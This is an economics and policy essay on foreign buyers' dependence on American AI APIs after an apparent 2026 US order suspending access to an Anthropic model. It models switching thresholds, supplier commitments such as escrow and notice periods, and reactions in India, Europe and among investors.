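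Suppose the interruption also does 300 of damage, because a hospital has to cancel operations or a bank can't process payments. The API is then worth 100 − 347.5q, and the threshold falls to about 9%. Critical users, meaning those an interruption would damage most, should therefore leave first. A company can get enormous value from AI and still suffer little damage from an interruption.

| Value of the open model | Ordinary user leaves if the yearly risk exceeds | Critical user leaves if the yearly risk exceeds |
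|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 19% |
| 70 | 63% | 9% |
| 90 | 31% | 3% |

These figures assume a long cut-off. An 18-day cut-off like June's costs an ordinary company less than 5 even with no alternative, so the company should keep the API even if it expects one every year. A critical user may suffer most of the damage on the first day, so its threshold is still only about 10%.

A critical user can also keep the API and have an open model installed as a spare. If the spare costs 5 a year and takes over at once, a cut-off costs 30 and does no further damage. Keeping both is then better than using only the API if the risk of a cut-off is above about 1.6%, and better than using only the open model if the risk is below 83%. A spare for a complicated system costs more. If it costs 25 a year, keeping both is the best choice only when the risk is between about 8% and 17%. Critical users may therefore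 prepare to leave without leaving, but the supplier loses most of its leverage over them either way.

### How a supplier can make restraint credible

A supplier that wants to keep critical users can make it harder for itself to cut them off, but several ways of doing this don't protect them from the supplier's government.

| Commitment | Does it protect a foreign buyer from a US government order? | What happens to revocability |
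|---|---|---|
| Second supplier in the United States | No | A full cut-off needs both suppliers to act |
| Second supplier abroad with its own copy | Largely | A full cut-off needs another government's help |
| Local servers managed from abroad | No | Almost unchanged |
| Local servers with no outside connection | For a while | Slower, and the customer must cooperate |
| Weights in escrow abroad | Yes, if the buyer has chips to run them | None once the buyer has the weights |
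| Three months' notice | Only if the government agrees to it | Three months slower |
| Treaty | Yes, apart from its exceptions | Limited to the cases the treaty allows |

Chip companies have long used second suppliers to reduce buyers' risk of being cut off. Intel licensed AMD to make its processors in the early 1980s, partly because IBM didn't want to depend on one company. Andrea Shepard (1987) showed that a chip designer can gain by licensing a competitor, because competition commits both companies to good service and customers buy more as a result. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini (1988) similarly argued that customers are more willing to spend money adopting a product if they know a second supplier will keep its price down later.

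Anthropic already sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which protects customers if one cloud fails. This did not protect foreign customers in June, because all three companies are American. A European company with its own copy of the weights would protect them much better, but few frontier developers would accept the risk of a leak, and the US government might not allow it.

Local hosting puts the supplier's property within reach of the buyer's courts. Williamson compared such property to a hostage, since a supplier that breaks its word could lose it. But servers give the buyer little security if the supplier can wipe them from abroad. AWS manages its AI Factories from outside, so a bank with one on its premises may be no safer from an American order to cut off service than a bank that uses the ordinary cloud. Google's disconnected version is safer because Google can't switch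 it off remotely.

Some suppliers promise to resist orders to cut customers off. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions that Microsoft has told European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. But Microsoft would have to obey the order while the case was pending unless a judge paused it. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same evening.

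In an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps a copy of the product and gives it to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Software companies have done this with source code for decades, and Microsoft said in 2025 that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if needed. For model weights, the agreed event could be a government order to stop service. The buyer would then receive a permanent copy of the model the government wanted to withdraw, so governments are unlikely to allow escrow for a frontier model, though they might for an older one. If the older model were worth 85 to the buyer, compared with 100 for the frontier model, and were ready to use at once, the buyer would lose 15 in a year-long cut-off.

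A provider gives up much less by agreeing to a notice period. With three months' notice, the company in the example could install the open model while the API was still running, and a cut-off would cost it 22.5 in total. The API would be worth 77.5 in that year, so even a critical user certain to lose it would do better to use it until then. Three months is far too long when a customer is using the API to attack hospitals, so a contract could allow immediate suspension for misuse and require notice in all other cases.

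But a supplier can't promise notice on its government's behalf. Chicago Policy Review proposes an agreement between the United States and its allies that would set out how much capability each country receives, when Washington can restrict it and what protection the country has against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would report incidents and limit onward transfers. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer quoted by Gupta, wants "allied-tier treatment" for India or at least a transparent framework. An ordinary trade agreement probably wouldn't be enough. Most, including the WTO's agreement on services, have an exception for essential security interests, and the Commerce Department cited national security in June.

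### What India did after June

India, Anthropic's second-largest market, had the most visible reaction. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026), published two days after the order, reports that the investor Mohandas Pai proposed a government AI fund of about $5 billion a year. It also reports that Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, called for using smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Neither proposal was backed by a government plan. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy.

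Some of the spending that looks like a response to the suspension began before it. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* presents its list of government support as a reaction to the suspension. The support totals about 2,194 crore rupees (roughly $230 million), and almost half of it, 1,058.5 crore, goes to BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. But BharatGen had already received 988.6 crore of that in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Govt to release national AI Framework within 10 days*. The government was also planning to nearly double the budget of its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, before the suspension, according to Outlook Business' *Explained*.

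The computing involved is modest. By August, the Indian government had approved about 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough for little more than three training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. India has also ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system, equivalent to between 550 and 1,100 H200 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. This much computing could support useful models in Indian languages, but it won't produce a substitute for Mythos 5.

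India's IT ministry did change its approach. Its most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the ministry was testing critical code with other AI models, which he put at 60–70% as capable as Mythos, though he didn't explain how he had measured this. The ministry was still seeking access to Mythos 5, so the other models were a backup of the kind the example suggests a critical user should keep. Gupta also reports that Indian companies were looking at open models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen, though companies may not use the models they evaluate.

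In November, Indian officials told reporters that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, starting with areas such as defence and aerospace (Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026)). This would fit the prediction that critical users leave first, but the officials were unnamed and the policy wasn't yet in force. India's defence sector was already developing models that run without an outside connection, so it may not have had much foreign AI to give up.

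### Europe and elsewhere

RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists two large projects that Europeans announced around the time of the suspension. The European Commission published a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Both must have taken months to prepare, so the suspension can't have caused them, though it may help them get funding. *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that President Macron said France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI, but, like the two projects, this isn't a purchase.

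Competitors reacted faster than governments. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana offered a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but models take too long to train for these to have been built in response to the order.

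They also cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open models grew from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so the suspension doesn't explain it. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and many look for low prices, so they are a poor guide to what a bank or ministry would do.

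Even a successful sovereign computing plan leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers. India has brought more than 38,000 GPUs into its programme, and American companies design nearly all such chips. But an open model running on those chips is much harder to cut off than an American API.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations avoid being locked into one provider, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also admit that a developer can't control weights after release. The letter had 32 signatories on its first day (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*,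 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The letter doesn't mention the suspension. Willison thinks it was meant to head off American limits on open models, and that the Fable 5 case made such limits a reasonable worry. The journalist Michael Shepard (2026) notes that the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot either, although it came soon after Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shepard also notes that open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia.

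Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft all signed the letter, so it is better evidence of what sellers of complements want than of what buyers fear. Anthropic isn't among the signatories. Some large buyers of AI, including Siemens and Spotify, also signed, but signing didn't commit them to buying or cancelling anything.

### Evidence that buyers stayed

Anthropic's revenue rose to about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The quarter began the day after the government lifted the restrictions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts growth at about 45% in three months, which he considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames stronger competition, unpopular models and the rule that Anthropic keep customers' Fable data for 30 days, and doesn't mention the suspension. If he is right,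 Anthropic lost more business because it oversaw its customers than because the government revoked access.

Investors also seem to have recovered quickly. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the suspension barely changed its central forecast for Anthropic's value, and the company priced its share offering in November. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return and damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that customers left.

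These figures rule out a mass departure, but they can't show what foreign buyers did, because they include American buyers. Large customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so a bank that decided in June to leave might still have been paying in September. Growth might also have been faster without the suspension.

Total revenue would be a poor measure of lost leverage even if it counted only foreign customers. Suppose a supplier has 90 ordinary customers who would each lose 47.5 from a cut-off and 10 critical ones who would each lose 347.5. If the critical customers leave, the supplier loses 10% of its customers but about 45% of the total harm it can threaten (3,475 of 7,750). If they stay but set up a backup, the supplier loses almost as much leverage and no revenue.

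### Does using the threat destroy it?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that once Washington shows that access can end overnight, other countries learn that American AI is a risk and look for alternatives. In the example, whether a buyer switches depends on how much its estimate of the risk rises. If the June order raised that estimate from 1% to 5%, neither the ordinary nor the critical user would switch to an open model worth 70. If the estimate rose to 10%, only the critical user would switch.

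A second restriction would probably matter more than the first, because buyers could no longer treat the June order as a one-off. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum in June predicting another clash between Anthropic and the government within about six weeks. Within two weeks of the order, OpenAI had limited the early release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but that delayed a new model and didn't take away one that customers were already using.

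Buyers in other industries have had mixed success in replacing a supplier that cut them off. Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, and that gas fell from over 40% of EU gas imports in 2021 to about 8% in 2023. Europe paid heavily for the change, but it could buy gas from Norway, the United States and others. Japan had more trouble replacing Chinese rare earths. After China disrupted exports to it in 2010, Japan spent years developing other sources, but more than a decade later it still got about 60% of its supply from China. When China restricted exports again in 2025, some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. China could still threaten buyers because almost nobody else could process rare earths on a large scale.

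AI for drafting letters or answering customers is closer to gas, because the best open models are only about a generation behind and a downloaded copy can't be withdrawn. AI for finding flaws in critical software may be closer to rare earths for now. India kept asking for Mythos 5 even after Washington had shown it could withdraw the model, because the ministry's alternatives were worse. Changing suppliers can also carry political risk. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant quoted by Gupta, warned that Washington might treat widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal.

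Clear rules could also help preserve the threat of a cut-off. The June order gave no detailed reasons, so any foreign buyer could imagine being next. If Washington had committed to cutting off only customers who misuse a model or governments at war with an ally, a Japanese hospital could judge its own risk to be close to zero and use the API even for critical work. More customers would then keep relying on access that the United States could cut off, but it couldn't threaten Japan with a cut-off in a dispute over tariffs.

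No list of rules would cover everything, for the reason Grossman and Hart gave. The problem in June was a newly discovered way around Fable 5's safeguards, and few agreements written in 2025 would have covered it. A government could still commit to a procedure, such as giving its reasons within a few days, keeping older models available and letting an allied government ask for a review. Customers already had an older model to use in June. Giving written reasons would have slowed the government very little and helped a bank in Mumbai judge whether another cutoff was likely.
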